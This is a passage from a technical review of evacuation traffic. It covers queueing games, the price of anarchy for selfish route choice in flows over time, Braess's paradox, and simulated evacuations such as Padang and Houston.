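Florida's counters showed a similar pattern during Hurricane Irma in 2017. Ren (2020), in *Analysis of Roadway Traffic During Hurricane Irma*, examined 75 stations and found none where flow exceeded the road's theoretical capacity. Yet 7 of the 16 freeway stations with speed data reached the manual's worst grade, meaning traffic was so dense that it had broken down. At one station in the southeast, traffic jammed although flow never passed 64 percent of capacity. Further along, the road narrows from five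 lanes to three, which can carry about 60 percent as much traffic, so the narrowing could explain the low flow without any capacity drop.

Some bottlenecks may appear only during evacuations. In *Examining freeway bottleneck features during a mass evacuation*, Staes, Bertini and colleagues (2021) found one at the exit to a service plaza on Florida's Turnpike during the Irma evacuation. It was active for 27.5 hours over three periods, and its outflow was well below what they expected for such a fast road. A model that includes only ordinary weekday bottlenecks would leave it out.

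Low outflow lengthens the whole evacuation. *Investigating Traffic Resilience and Clearance Time in Hurricane Evacuations* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that clearance time fell as lane capacity rose in observed traffic from Hurricanes Irma and Ian. In the Harris County experiment, getting 1.5 million cars past six safe points in 15 hours would take about eight freeway lanes at each point if each lane carried 2,000 cars an hour, but 11 to 13 at Wolshon's rates.

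### Vickrey's bottleneck

The two-zone example treats an hour at home and an hour in a queue as equally bad, but departure-time games give them different weights. The best-known is economist William Vickrey's 1969 model of commuters who pass through a single bottleneck and all want to arrive at the same time.

In the version that Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026) use in *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, a commuter's cost is

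minutes in the queue + β × minutes early + γ × minutes late.

The early penalty β is below 1, so people would rather arrive a minute early than queue for a minute. In Vickrey's original game, all commuters have the same penalty rates, so at equilibrium they all have the same total penalty from queueing and from arriving early or late. Otherwise someone would switch to a time with a lower total. As *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains, people who arrive close to the preferred time therefore queue longest, and those who arrive well before or after it queue least.

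If 2,000 commuters use a bottleneck that passes 1,000 an hour, the rush lasts two hours. Let β = 0.5 and γ = 2. The first and last commuters do not queue, so the first one's early penalty must equal the last one's late penalty. The first therefore arrives 96 minutes early and the last 24 minutes late, since 0.5 × 96 = 2 × 24 = 48. A commuter who arrives exactly on time has no penalty and queues for 48 minutes. For every commuter, queueing time and penalty add up to the equivalent of 48 minutes in the queue.

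On average, half of that cost is queueing and half is the penalty for arriving early or late. A planner could remove the queue without changing anyone's arrival time by having each commuter leave home later, by exactly as long as they would have queued. The total cost would halve, so the price of anarchy is 2. But the plan is not an equilibrium, because a commuter who left a little earlier could arrive at the best time with almost no queue.

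Even commuters may have trouble reaching Vickrey's equilibrium by trial and error. Bar-Gera and colleagues proved that it is unstable under a broad class of day-to-day learning rules when commuters have different penalties for arriving early or late, and those who most dislike being early least dislike being late. Commuters are not guaranteed to settle at the equilibrium, however close to it they start. This is puzzling because real rush hours are fairly steady from day to day. The mismatch may come from the learning rules or from the model of the road.

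Equilibrium is easier to learn in other queues. Haviv and Ravner (2020), in *A survey of queueing systems with strategic timing of arrivals*, describe a simulation in which customers first pick arrival times at random and then increasingly choose the time that has given them the shortest average wait. Their arrivals end up very close to equilibrium. In a later simulation with limited information about the speed of service, arrivals did not get that close. Evacuees also have limited information, and they seldom get to try again.

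### The concert queueing game

Evacuees want to get out as soon as possible rather than at a preferred time, which makes their position more like that of people queueing for a concert with unreserved seats. Jain, Juneja and Shimkin (2010), in *The Concert Queueing Game*, modelled a crowd that wants to be served early but dislikes waiting in line. The doors open at time 0, and each person's cost is

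α × hours in the queue + β × hours from opening until served.

Let T be the time needed to serve everyone. The derivation of the price of anarchy takes four steps.

1. In equilibrium, the server works without a break until T. If there were a gap, someone who was due to come later could arrive during it and be served at once.
2. The last person arrives at T and does not wait. Arriving any earlier would mean queueing without being served sooner than T, unless that person got ahead of someone else. The last person's cost is therefore βT.
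3. Everyone has the same preferences and can choose any arrival time, so everyone pays βT.
4. In the optimum, people arrive exactly when the server is ready for them. Nobody queues, and service times are spread evenly from 0 to T, so the average cost is βT/2.

The ratio is βT divided by βT/2, or 2. It does not depend on how much people dislike queueing, because if they dislike it more, they queue less, and the cost stays the same.

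With 2,000 people, 1,000 served each hour and α = β = 1, the first person arrives two hours before opening. Others follow at 500 an hour, so 1,000 are in line when the doors open. The first person waits two hours and is served at opening, someone who arrives at opening waits one hour and is served at hour 1, and the last person is served at hour 2 without waiting. Each of them has a cost of 2, while the average cost in the optimum is 1.

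This equilibrium depends on people being able to line up before the opening. If everyone arrived exactly at opening time, anyone could beat the crowd by coming a minute earlier. Most roads have no opening time, so a family that leaves before the official start of an evacuation just drives away. Contraflow lanes are an exception. According to Wolshon, preparing them before Katrina restricted traffic west of New Orleans for about two hours, and the cars that had built up behind the starting point surged through once the lanes opened. But the preparations had held those cars up, and there is no sign that their drivers had come early for a place in line.

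A version of the game without early arrivals is closer to an evacuation in which nobody can leave before the warning. *When to arrive at a queue with tardiness costs?* (2013) solves the game with and without them, and Haviv and Ravner summarise the results. If anyone who comes before opening gets a random place in the queue, coming early is pointless. The outcome then depends on how much people dislike queueing.

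- If α is no greater than β, everyone arrives at the opening and the price of anarchy is (α + β)/β. When only the time of escape matters, α is 0 and the ratio is 1, as in the two-zone example. When α is half of β, the ratio is 1.5.
- If α is greater than β, only some people arrive at the opening, and the ratio is 2. With 2,000 cars, an exit that passes 1,000 an hour and α = 2β, about 1,333 cars leave at once, nobody leaves for the next hour, and the other 667 leave during the hour after that.

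People in danger presumably care more about getting out than about sitting in traffic, so the first case seems the better guide to a sudden evacuation. In that case, people rush to leave as soon as the warning comes, and the price of anarchy is between 1 and 2. Like Jain and colleagues' figure of 2, this measures queueing as well as escape times. In all these versions, the server never stops while people remain, so the average escape time is as short as it can be.

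The ratio can exceed 2 when some households are in more danger than others. The order of the queue depends on α relative to β, so priority goes to those most willing to wait, who need not be those with the most to lose. Suppose the households in 1,000 of 3,000 cars are harmed four times as much as the others by each hour of delay, and also find queueing four times as bad. The ratio of α to β is then the same for everyone, so the urgent cases get no priority. An optimal plan would let them out first. Total harm in the equilibrium is three times that under the optimal plan, the most that Jain and colleagues found possible when β varies fourfold.

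Dividing the crowd into groups reduces the loss. If the doors admit group A from the start and group B only from hour 1, everyone in A has the same cost as A's last person, which is 1 when β = 1. Everyone in B still has a cost of 2. The average cost falls from 2 to 1.5, and nobody is worse off. With n equal groups, the price of anarchy falls to 1 + 1/n. This resembles a phased evacuation in which a barrier stops B's cars until hour 1. If the phases are only advice, B's households can leave with A.

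Much of the waste in these games comes from the queue's order of service. In *Contention Issues in Congestion Games*, Koutsoupias and Papakonstantinopoulou studied a game in which travellers slow down only those who set off at the same moment, like passengers on one boat, so nobody can get ahead of later travellers by leaving early. With many players, the price of anarchy is only about 1.06.

### Households that would rather leave later

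Before a hurricane, some households have reason to leave after their slot rather than before it, because leaving early can mean lost wages and extra hotel nights, and the storm may then turn away. *When to arrive at a queue with earliness, tardiness and waiting costs* (2017) adds a comparable penalty to a queueing game, for the effort of arriving earlier than one would like. Its example is a commuter who sets off at four in the morning to avoid traffic.

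An early departure can soon look unnecessary if the forecast changes, as it did during Hurricane Irma. Wolshon, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Traffic Characteristics of Megaregion Mass Evacuations*, report that 67 hours before landfall, forecasters expected the storm to strike southeast Florida and move up the east coast. At 46 hours before landfall, they expected it to hit the Florida Keys and move up the west coast. Ren found that traffic was already flowing back into the southeast 33 hours before landfall, possibly because residents had seen the new forecast. Some of that traffic may instead have been evacuees from elsewhere looking for shelter.

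When B left early, the exit was always in use, but it can stand idle when people leave late, and that lost capacity cannot be recovered. Suppose dangerous winds will reach the exit of the two-zone example after two hours, and A's households wait until the second hour to see whether the storm turns. The exit is idle for the first hour and then receives 2,000 cars in the second. When the winds arrive, 1,000 cars are still queueing, or 1,100 if capacity drops by 10 percent. The clearance time rises from two hours to three, or to 3.2 with the drop.

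Vickrey's game suggests that well-informed households would not all wait so long. Suppose the preferred time is a deadline, the last safe moment to get out. Getting out a minute early is still as bad as half a minute in the queue, but getting out a minute late is now as bad as 20 minutes in the queue. At equilibrium, the first of the 2,000 cars gets out 117 minutes before the deadline and the last about three minutes after it, so only about 50 cars are late. The car that gets out exactly at the deadline has the longest wait, almost an hour.

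That leaves little room for error. If the exit passed only 900 cars an hour and everyone kept to the same departure times, about 240 cars would miss the deadline instead of 50. Households can also misjudge the danger of being late. According to Wolshon and colleagues, Hurricane Michael was forecast to be a Category 1 or 2 storm 54 hours before it reached Florida in 2018, but it came ashore as a Category 5. Anyone who timed their departure by that forecast would have set the penalty for leaving late far too low.

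## How much can selfish route choice delay an evacuation in theory?

At a single exit, selfish drivers do not reduce the number of cars that get out each hour. With a choice of roads, they can all queue for one and leave another empty, which makes the evacuation take longer. This can lengthen clearance time by at most a third if the roads never meet, but the increase has no limit on networks where queues block junctions.

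### Flows over time

The standard model is a flow over time, which treats traffic as a continuous stream moving through a network. Each road takes a fixed time to drive and has a bottleneck like Vickrey's at its entrance, where cars queue in order of arrival. Drivers enter the network at a fixed rate and choose only their route. Each driver takes the route that gets them out soonest, allowing for the queues they will find when they reach each road. The resulting equilibrium is called a Nash flow over time.

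Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch (2021) proved in *Continuity, Uniqueness and Long-Term Behavior of Nash Flows Over Time* that all equilibria have the same journey times when there is one starting point, one destination and a constant inflow. The price of stability therefore equals the price of anarchy and, unlike in EGRES, an adviser has no better equilibrium to recommend.

Researchers compare the equilibrium with two ideal plans. A *quickest flow* gets a given number of cars to safety in the shortest clearance time. An *earliest arrival flow* maximises the number of cars that have reached safety at every moment, so it minimises the mean evacuation time. With one starting point and one destination, an earliest arrival flow always exists and is also a quickest flow.

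Ford and Fulkerson found a simple way to construct a quickest flow. Send cars along each route p at a steady rate f_p, and stop when a car could no longer arrive by time T. If the route takes τ_p hours, the number of cars safe by T is

sum over all routes of f_p × (T − τ_p).

The shortest clearance time is the smallest T for which some choice of rates makes this sum large enough.

### A short road and a long road

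Suppose cars enter at 2,000 an hour for two hours. Road A takes one hour and road B takes three, and each can carry 1,000 cars an hour.

If everyone takes A, its queue grows by 1,000 cars an hour. A driver who enters after h hours waits h hours and then drives for one, arriving at 2h + 1 hours. The last driver needs three hours by A, the same as by B, and every earlier driver is faster by A than by B. Nobody gains by switching, so this is the equilibrium. The last car arrives at five hours, and the mean evacuation time is three hours.

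For the best plan, both roads should run at full capacity:

1,000(T − 1) + 1,000(T − 3) = 4,000, so T = 4.

The planner sends half of the first hour's cars by B and everyone else by A, which gives a mean evacuation time of 2.75 hours. Selfish routing adds 25 percent to the clearance time but only 9 percent to the mean. After three hours, 2,000 cars are safe either way. After four hours, 3,000 are safe under selfish routing and 4,000 under the planner's routing.

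This plan is hard to maintain, like the optimum for the two roads out of town. A driver the planner sends by B at the start loses two hours so that people who have not yet left home face a shorter queue.

The loss also depends on how many people leave. The cases in the table have the same roads and inflow rate, and differ only in how long cars keep entering.

| Cars | Clearance, selfish (hours) | Clearance, best (hours) | Ratio | Mean, selfish (hours) | Mean, best (hours) | Ratio |
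|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 3 | 2.75 | 1.09 |
| 8,000 | 7 | 6 | 1.17 | 4.5 | 3.88 | 1.16 |
| 20,000 | 13 | 12 | 1.08 | 7.8 | 6.95 | 1.12 |

With 2,000 cars, B is too slow to help anyone. With more than 4,000, later drivers find that A and B both take three hours, so they split evenly and both roads fill up. From then on, the evacuation stays one hour behind the best plan. In a long evacuation, this delay increases the mean time proportionally more than the clearance time, because the mean is shorter.

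More generally, Correa, Cristi and Oosterwijk (2019) note in *On the Price of Anarchy for flows over time* that the price of anarchy for clearance time approaches 1 on any fixed network as the number of cars grows. The result assumes that cars enter at a constant rate no higher than the network's capacity.

### How bad the clearance time can get

For separate roads, Correa and Oosterwijk's team proved that evacuation with selfish route choice takes at most 4/3 as long as the best possible evacuation. If both roads in the example were an hour shorter, evacuation would reach this limit, taking four hours with selfish route choice and three at best.

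Selfish route choice can cause longer delays on roads that join and split. Correa and colleagues proved that selfish evacuation on these roads takes at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times as long as the quickest flow, provided that selfish drivers enter at the same rate as in that flow. The proof has three steps.

1. Count the cars queueing for every road at the earliest moment the last driver could reach it. Divided by the hourly inflow, this number is an upper limit on the gap between the selfish and the best clearance time. In the example the last driver finds 2,000 cars queueing for A, and the inflow is 2,000 an hour, so the gap is at most one hour. It is in fact exactly one hour.
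2. Suppose cars that enter an hour apart reach safety x hours apart. (In the example, x is 2.) For each hour of entries, all the queues together grow by at most ln x times the hourly inflow. Those cars take x hours to arrive, so the growth per hour of arrivals is at most (ln x)/x times the hourly inflow. That fraction is never more than 1/e.
3. Over the whole evacuation, the queues therefore cannot exceed 1/e times the hourly inflow times the selfish clearance time. The gap is then at most 1/e, or 37 percent, of the selfish clearance time, which gives the ratio 1/(1 − 1/e) = e/(e − 1).

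On some networks, the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 1.58. These networks have a fast highway that narrows repeatedly, with a slower route branching off before each narrowing. All the drivers stay on the highway because the slower routes become worth taking only as the last car sets off. The ratio is 1.33 with three routes to safety and 1.46 with five.

The condition on the inflow matters because, in the quickest flow, cars may enter more slowly than they would on their own, so a planner would have to hold some back, for instance with traffic lights on motorway ramps. Correa and colleagues conjectured that holding cars back was unnecessary, since letting the same cars in faster should never make the last one arrive later. If so, the 1.58 limit would hold on every network with one starting point and one destination.

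The conjecture is false. José Correa published a counterexample in October 2026, according to Dahlmeier, Paschmanns and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time*. A faster start can therefore delay the finish, even in a model where roads never lose capacity. The counterexample doesn't show that the ratio can exceed 1.58, but it removes the argument that it can't. Graf, Ritter and Vargas Koch (2026), in *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls*, report that the only known limits for general networks require changing road capacities.

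The conjecture holds for some simple networks, including those made up of a series of stages, where drivers choose among parallel roads at each stage. For these networks, 1.58 is the exact worst case, because *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO* (2025) contains examples that approach it.

### Lowering capacities in advance

A planner who cannot tell drivers where to go may still be able to change the roads. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Anshelevich (2010), in *A Stackelberg Strategy for Routing Flow over Time*, worked out how. The planner computes a quickest flow, lowers the capacity of each road to the rate at which that flow uses it, and then lets drivers choose. (In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move before the others choose theirs.)

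With this strategy, selfish evacuees' clearance time is at most 1.58 times the best possible on the original roads. The sum of their evacuation times is at most 2e/(e − 1), or about 3.16, times the smallest possible sum. Both results assume one starting point, one destination and a constant inflow.

The strategy caps the delay from selfish route choice but does not always reduce it. In the example with roads A and B, the quickest flow already uses both at full capacity, so the planner would change nothing and selfish drivers would still need five hours. Dahlmeier and colleagues point out that the required capacity cuts can be large on other networks. Such cuts would be hard to defend to people leaving ahead of a storm.

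No similar guarantee exists for the number of people safe by a given time. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, Koch and Skutella showed that the worst-case ratio for this measure grows with the logarithm of the number of junctions. These theorems are therefore less reassuring for an official who does not know when the danger will arrive than for one who cares only about when the last car gets out.

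### When an extra road makes things worse

Lowering capacities helps most where selfish drivers use a road that the quickest flow leaves empty. Correa and colleagues give an example, adapted here so that 2,000 cars an hour enter for two hours. Two routes lead to safety, one through junction U and one through junction V. Each has a narrow road, which passes 1,000 cars an hour and takes no time when clear, and a wide road, which takes an hour. The narrow road comes first on the route through U and last on the route through V. If half the cars take each route, no queues form and every trip takes an hour, so the last car arrives three hours after the first one enters.

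Now suppose a new link lets drivers cross from U to V instantly. The quickest way out is along both narrow roads, and all the early drivers take it. Queues form at the first narrow road and later at the second. A driver who enters after h hours now arrives after 2h hours instead of h + 1, so the last car arrives after four hours instead of three.

This is a form of Braess's paradox. Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make selfish traffic slower. In his original model, where traffic does not vary over time, the new road can lengthen every driver's trip. When queues build up over time, the road can delay only some drivers. In this example, opening the link means that people who leave in the first hour arrive sooner and people who leave in the second hour arrive later, while the mean evacuation time stays at two hours. Closing the link would reduce clearance time by an hour but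 delay the people who leave in the first hour.

The paradox can be more severe when traffic is modelled over time than in the older static model. Macko, Larson and Steskal (2010) showed in *Braess's Paradox for Flows Over Time* that closing roads in a network with n junctions can shorten the longest trip any driver makes by a factor of almost n − 1, compared with at most n/2 in the static model. With ten junctions, that is almost nine compared with at most five. They also found networks that have the paradox in one direction but not when every road is reversed, so a network that avoids it for returning traffic may still have it during an evacuation.

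Chen, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity*, established which networks are immune whatever their travel times and capacities. The only immune networks are those where drivers choose a road at the start and every later junction has only one way out, and those made by joining several such networks end to end. On all of them, letting cars in faster never delays the last car, so the 1.58 limit holds without controlling the inflow.

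That condition closely resembles the rule for confluent routes, so the rule may remove the junctions where selfish drivers do the most harm. But the theorem covers only a single starting point, so it does not guarantee that a plan with hundreds of neighbourhoods would avoid this harm.

Widening roads is not a reliable remedy either. Dahlmeier and colleagues studied the journey time drivers eventually face if cars keep entering at a constant rate. Extra capacity can increase this time, and choosing where to add capacity on a limited budget is NP-hard. The journey time also changes only when capacities cross certain thresholds. If road A in the earlier example passed 1,500 cars an hour instead of 1,000, its queue would still grow until the trip took three hours, but this would take six hours of departures. If departures lasted only two hours, the wider road would reduce clearance time from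 5 hours to 3 hours 40 minutes, so long-run results can mislead planners of short evacuations.

Experiments with real evacuees are rare. Wang and Lv (2025), in *Exploring Braess' paradox in pedestrian evacuation traffic*, sent groups of 10 to 60 people through two corridor layouts based on Braess's network, one with two paths and one with four. They used the results to calibrate a model of route choice, which they applied to other cases. The paradox did not occur when the crowd was large and people knew the whole network, but it could occur when they knew only part of it.

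Wang and Lv's model may explain why large crowds avoid the paradox. They assumed that the delay in a corridor grows in proportion to the number of people using it. In a large crowd, this delay far exceeds the time needed to walk an empty corridor, so selfish route choice approaches the optimum. The result is weak evidence about cars because the model does not represent changes over time and assumes that queues of pedestrians do not cause the breakdowns seen on roads.

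### Queues that block a junction

The limits so far assume that queues take up no space. They no longer hold when a queue spills back onto the road behind it. Suppose 4,000 cars come down a street to a fork, at up to 2,000 an hour. The left road is short, but it has room for only 50 cars and lets out 100 an hour. The right road takes an hour to drive and can carry 1,000 cars an hour.

The left road soon fills up. A driver who turns left still waits only half an hour, because the road cannot hold a longer queue, while turning right takes an hour. So every driver at the front of the line waits for a space on the left. The drivers behind cannot get past, and the right road stays empty. The last car gets out after 40 hours. The best plan uses both roads and takes about four and a half hours. If the left road were closed, selfish drivers would all get out in five hours.

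Israel and Sering (2020), in *The Impact of Spillback on the Price of Anarchy*, used a network of this shape to show that the ratio grows without limit as the short road's outflow shrinks. Making all capacities equal does not prevent this, because many parallel roads feeding a single one can produce the same blockage.

They did find a limit for networks whose capacities a planner has already lowered in the way Bhaskar and colleagues propose. Let c be the smallest fraction of its normal outflow that any road keeps when spillback slows it. If c is greater than 1/e, selfish clearance time is at most

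ce/(ce − 1)

times the best. Without spillback, c is 1 and the limit is the familiar 1.58. It rises to 1.85 when c is 0.8 and to 3.78 when c is 0.5, and below about 0.37 there is none. At the fork in the example, the street keeps only a twentieth of its outflow.

Spillback can also shorten the clearance time under selfish routing. Israel and Sering constructed a network where a full road keeps drivers off a route that would have delayed everyone.

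### Drivers with other aims or less information

Before a hurricane, a household may prefer a familiar road or one with petrol stations to the route that would get it out earliest, as long as it reaches safety before the storm arrives. Oosterwijk, Schmand and Schröder (2021), in *Bicriteria Nash Flows over Time*, modelled drivers who choose the route they like best among those that meet a deadline.

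For these drivers, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, whether it is measured by clearance time or by the number of people out by the deadline. The result uses a network with several stages in a row. At each stage, drivers choose between a road they like that takes an hour and one they dislike that takes no time, and then everyone uses a shared road. With eight stages, a ten-hour deadline and a capacity of 1,000 cars an hour on every road, the best plan gets 10,000 cars out in time, but the worst equilibrium gets only 2,000 out. At each stage, some drivers take the slow road and later ones take the fast road, so both groups reach the shared road at the same time. The resulting queues delay the cars behind them until it is too late to meet the deadline.

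When evacuees choose routes selfishly on separate roads, at least half as many people get out by the deadline as under the best possible plan, and clearance takes at most 1.58 times as long. Oosterwijk and colleagues proved that neither bound can be improved.

All these drivers know how queues will develop, but real drivers with a navigation app know more about current traffic than about traffic an hour from now. *The Price of Anarchy for Instantaneous Dynamic Equilibria* (Graf and Harks, 2022) studies drivers who choose the route that looks quickest at each junction, given the queues at that moment. This makes no difference for roads A and B, because the only queue is at the fork, where everyone can see it. On larger networks, choosing routes this way can lead people to drive in circles.

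In one of their examples, with figures scaled to cars, 3,000 cars leave one town in the first hour and 4,000 leave another in the second. Drivers from the first town can take a direct road to safety or go through the second town. Both routes look equally quick at first, and 2,000 cars go through the second town. By the time they arrive, its residents have formed a three-hour queue, so half of the 2,000 turn round and drive back to the first town. The last car reaches safety after seven hours, when six were possible, and time in traffic totals 25,000 vehicle-hours instead of 22,000. More drivers would have taken the direct road if they had foreseen the queue.

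If everyone is heading for the same destination, the evacuation always ends, but Graf and Harks found that in the worst case the price of anarchy grows at least in proportion to the number of cars. With several destinations, some drivers may circle forever. An evacuation counts as having one destination if any safe point will do, but not if each family is trying to reach particular relatives.

### From worst cases to a particular city

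If a city met all the conditions of the 1.58 theorem and could clear in 12 hours under the best plan, selfish route choice could delay the last car to about 19 hours at most. This limit rules out the disastrous delays that spillback can cause, but the loss could still be anywhere from nothing to about seven hours, which is too wide a range for setting the time of an evacuation order. The worst case occurs on a long highway with many narrowings, which is an unusual road layout.

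Few cities meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem allows only one starting point, but Harris County had 374 in the experiments with EGRES. Correa and colleagues describe the theory for several starting points and destinations as poorly understood. Departures before a hurricane rise and fall over many hours, so the inflow is not constant. The model also leaves out capacity drop and spillback.

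The unlimited ratios are equally poor forecasts. Each comes from a sequence of networks in which some feature grows more extreme, such as a road with almost no outflow. Israel and Sering proved that on any one network, even with spillback, the ratio stays below some constant however many cars leave. That constant may be large, and finding it requires studying the particular network. Planners can use these examples to choose places to inspect, such as short roads with little room just after a fork, and links that connect two bottlenecks.

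Finding the loss in a given city requires calculating both the selfish and the best evacuation on its roads. Correa and colleagues noted that no fast method was known for computing the equilibrium exactly, even with one starting point. Simulation is a practical substitute. Oosterwijk and colleagues report that Ziemke and colleagues found a strong connection between equilibria in this model and the traffic produced by MATSim, a simulator in which computer-generated travellers choose their own routes.

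## How large is the gap in simulated evacuations?

In a simulated tsunami evacuation of Padang, Indonesia, people who had learned selfish routes took about 7 percent longer on average to reach safety than people who allowed for the delay they caused others. In other simulations, the gap ranges from slightly below zero to more than 100 percent. The largest gaps come from comparing a good plan with the behaviour of evacuees who ignore the queues ahead of them. Ignoring queues seems to add far more delay than selfishness alone.

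### Padang on foot

Padang has about a million inhabitants, more than 300,000 of them living less than ten metres above sea level. Lämmel and Flötteröd used MATSim to simulate the evacuation of this low-lying area on foot, with 321,281 agents, one for each person there. The network has 6,289 junctions and 16,978 one-way streets. Agents leave each street in the order they entered it, at a limited rate. A full street admits nobody, so queues spill back into the streets leading to it.

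The agents choose only their routes. In each round, every agent walks one route to safety and records how long it took. Some agents then work out a new route from that round's travel times, while the others return to a route they have tried before, usually a quick one. After 200 rounds, the result is close to an equilibrium.

To approximate the system optimum, Lämmel and Flötteröd kept the same learning process and changed only what agents try to minimise. For each street, an agent now counts its own travel time plus a charge for the delay it causes others. As explained earlier, this delay is roughly the time left until the queue clears minus the time it takes to walk the street when it is clear. If the result is negative, the charge is zero. After each round, the program works backwards through each street's record to find when its queue cleared. Suppose a street takes one minute to walk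 when clear and has a queue that lasts until minute 30. An agent who joins at minute 10 and needs six minutes to get through counts those six minutes plus a charge of 19, so any other route with a total below 25 minutes looks better. An agent who joins at minute 29 has no charge.

| | Selfish routes | Routes with the charge | Selfish time is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean evacuation time | 1,718 seconds | 1,612 seconds | 6.6% |
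| Clearance time | about 69 minutes | about 66 minutes | about 5% |

The average saving is 106 seconds, but some people gain or lose much more. Many people near the coast reach safety more than ten minutes sooner, while people further inland mostly lose time. Those who live close to the safe area enter the last streets before the crowd, when the queue will still last a long time, so their charge is high. The charge in effect makes them give way to people from the coast, and Lämmel and Flötteröd note that some agents make detours to keep roads clear for others.

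In Padang, this helps the people whom the wave would reach first. But the charge depends on a person's place in the queue, not on how much danger they are in. If the people at the front were in more danger than those at the back, the same rule would delay the people most at risk.

The gap may be somewhat larger than these figures suggest, because the plan with the charge may not be the best possible. The formula for the charge treats each street separately, but the queues in Padang stretch back over many streets.

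The mean evacuation time can also be misleading. During the learning process, it fell quickly over the first rounds and then rose from about the tenth, although the agents were choosing better routes. The mean counted only people who escaped, and in the early rounds the wave caught some of those who started near the coast. As more people with long routes survived, the mean increased.

### Drivers who ignore the queues

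The selfish agents in Padang know where the queues will be because they have encountered them many times. *Evacuation Planning under Selfish Evacuation Routing* (Seekircher, 2017) assumes that drivers know much less. Some take the shortest route out, others take a random one because they do not know the area, and all keep to their route however long the queue. Drivers stuck in a queue could often save time by switching routes, so the result is not an equilibrium, although Seekircher calls it user-optimal.

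The tests cover parts of nine cities, each with 10 to 20 exits. Seekircher placed 500, 700, 800 or 900 evacuees on each network, in ten random arrangements for each number, which gave 360 cases. The traffic model divides the streets into sections that hold at most 14 cars each and moves the cars forward in steps of nine seconds. The same optimisation program times departures for both the selfish routes and the optimum, so the gap comes only from the choice of routes.

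Seekircher's charts show the selfish clearance time as a percentage of the optimum, on scales that run to 200 percent or a little more, but they give no averages. Seekircher also lists the percentage changes in clearance times when some exits close. The table gives the original times, calculated from those percentages, for one arrangement of 800 evacuees in each city. The optimum is at least as fast as the best plan Seekircher found by closing streets, so the last column gives the smallest possible gap.

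| City | Street sections | Selfish clearance time (steps) | Best plan with closures (steps) | Gap to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 68 | 22 | 15 | at least 47% |
| Stockholm | 76 | 26 | 21 | at least 24% |
| Paris | 79 | 29 | 21 | at least 38% |
| Sydney | 85 | 19 | 15 | at least 27% |
| Melbourne | 100 | 22 | 19 | at least 16% |
| Auckland | 120 | 27 | 21 | at least 29% |
| Lima | 140 | 18 | 13 | at least 38% |
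| New York | 152 | 14 | 12 | at least 17% |
| Dubai | 158 | 17 | 15 | at least 13% |

The number of evacuees matters more to the gap than the size of the network. Seekircher found that selfish clearance times rose further above those of the guided plans as more people had to leave. Network size does not explain the differences well, since Lima has twice as many sections as Berlin and still has one of the larger gaps.

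These evacuations are very small. Twenty-two steps last 3 minutes and 18 seconds, and the best plan for Berlin takes 2 minutes and 15 seconds, so one step more or less changes the gap by 5 to 8 percentage points. The simulated streets also have a high capacity, since six cars per step is 2,400 an hour in a single lane with a 30 km/h speed limit.

Selfish evacuations take longer than the best possible ones largely because some exits stand idle while others are jammed. When Seekircher closed a quarter of the exits at random, the time selfish drivers took to clear the city rose by 36 percent on average. But it did not rise in one of the three Berlin trials or one of the three Paris trials, because the last cars out were queueing elsewhere and had not been using the closed exits.

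A calculation for Harris County, Texas, shows the same effect on a larger scale. Islam and colleagues (2022) searched for good confluent routes and timetables for 1.5 million households. Their method, MIP-LNS, combines a mixed integer program with a large neighbourhood search, which improves a plan by changing a large part of it at a time.

1. Send every neighbourhood by the shortest route to the nearest of six safe points, and calculate the best timetable for those routes.
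2. Keep the routes of a random quarter of the neighbourhoods fixed, and let a commercial solver improve the rest of the plan.
3. Repeat this thirty times, fixing slightly fewer routes each time.

The first plan had a mean evacuation time of 3.36 hours and a clearance time of 13.5 hours. The best of ten searches reduced these to 2.12 and 5.77 hours. Going to the nearest exit made the mean 58 percent longer and more than doubled the clearance time, even with the best possible timetable. The last cars are delayed most because they are waiting for the busiest exits.

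Selfishness alone does not necessarily cause such a loss. Islam and colleagues showed that in EGRES, where players minimise their own evacuation time and cannot exceed a road's capacity, the schedule with the smallest sum of evacuation times is always an equilibrium. The nearest-exit calculation assumes fixed travel times, so its ratios are more useful than its estimates in hours.

### Leaving at once or in stages around Houston

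So far the evacuees have differed only in their routes. Lee and Kockelman (2021), in *Strategic Evacuation for Regional Events*, looked at when evacuees should leave, using the eight counties around Houston and Galveston and the flooding from Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Their scenario evacuates the whole region in 4.3 million vehicles. For comparison, about 2.5 million people left the Texas coast before Hurricane Rita in 2005.

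The planner decides how long the departure period lasts, up to 24 hours, and what share of the vehicles leaves in each fifth of it. All drivers follow this schedule, but they choose among ten shelters themselves, preferring those with room, and look for a faster route every five minutes. As the water rises, roads close at places and times based on river gauges and flood maps. To save computing time, each simulated car represents a thousand real ones.

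In the best schedule found, 52 percent of the vehicles leave in the first fifth of a 23.3-hour period, and 8, 18, 8 and 14 percent leave in the next four fifths. It was compared with a panic, in which everyone leaves in the first fifth, and with schedules that have the same shares over a shorter or longer period. The mean departure and evacuation times in the table are calculated as if cars leave at an even rate within each fifth.

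| Schedule | Mean departure (hours) | Mean time in traffic (hours) | Mean evacuation time (hours) | Clearance time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule, over 23.3 hours | 8.1 | 13.1 | 21.2 | 88.9 |
| Everyone in the first 4.7 hours | 2.3 | 15.7 | 18.0 | 85.8 |
| Same shares, over 14 hours | 4.9 | 14.4 | 19.3 | 84.8 |
| Same shares, over 30 hours | 10.4 | 11.9 | 22.3 | 94.0 |

Compared with the best schedule, panic adds 20 percent to the time in traffic, but people reach safety about three hours sooner on average, and the last person also arrives about three hours sooner.

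It comes out best in Lee and Kockelman's study because they minimised a different quantity. They added each vehicle's time in traffic to the time between its departure and the start of flooding at its origin, and counted an hour before flooding the same as an hour after. By this measure, the best schedule totals 16.8 hours per vehicle and panic totals 21.1, or 26 percent more. Of the 4.3-hour difference, 2.6 hours are extra time in traffic and 1.7 hours are because vehicles in the panic depart further from the start of local flooding.

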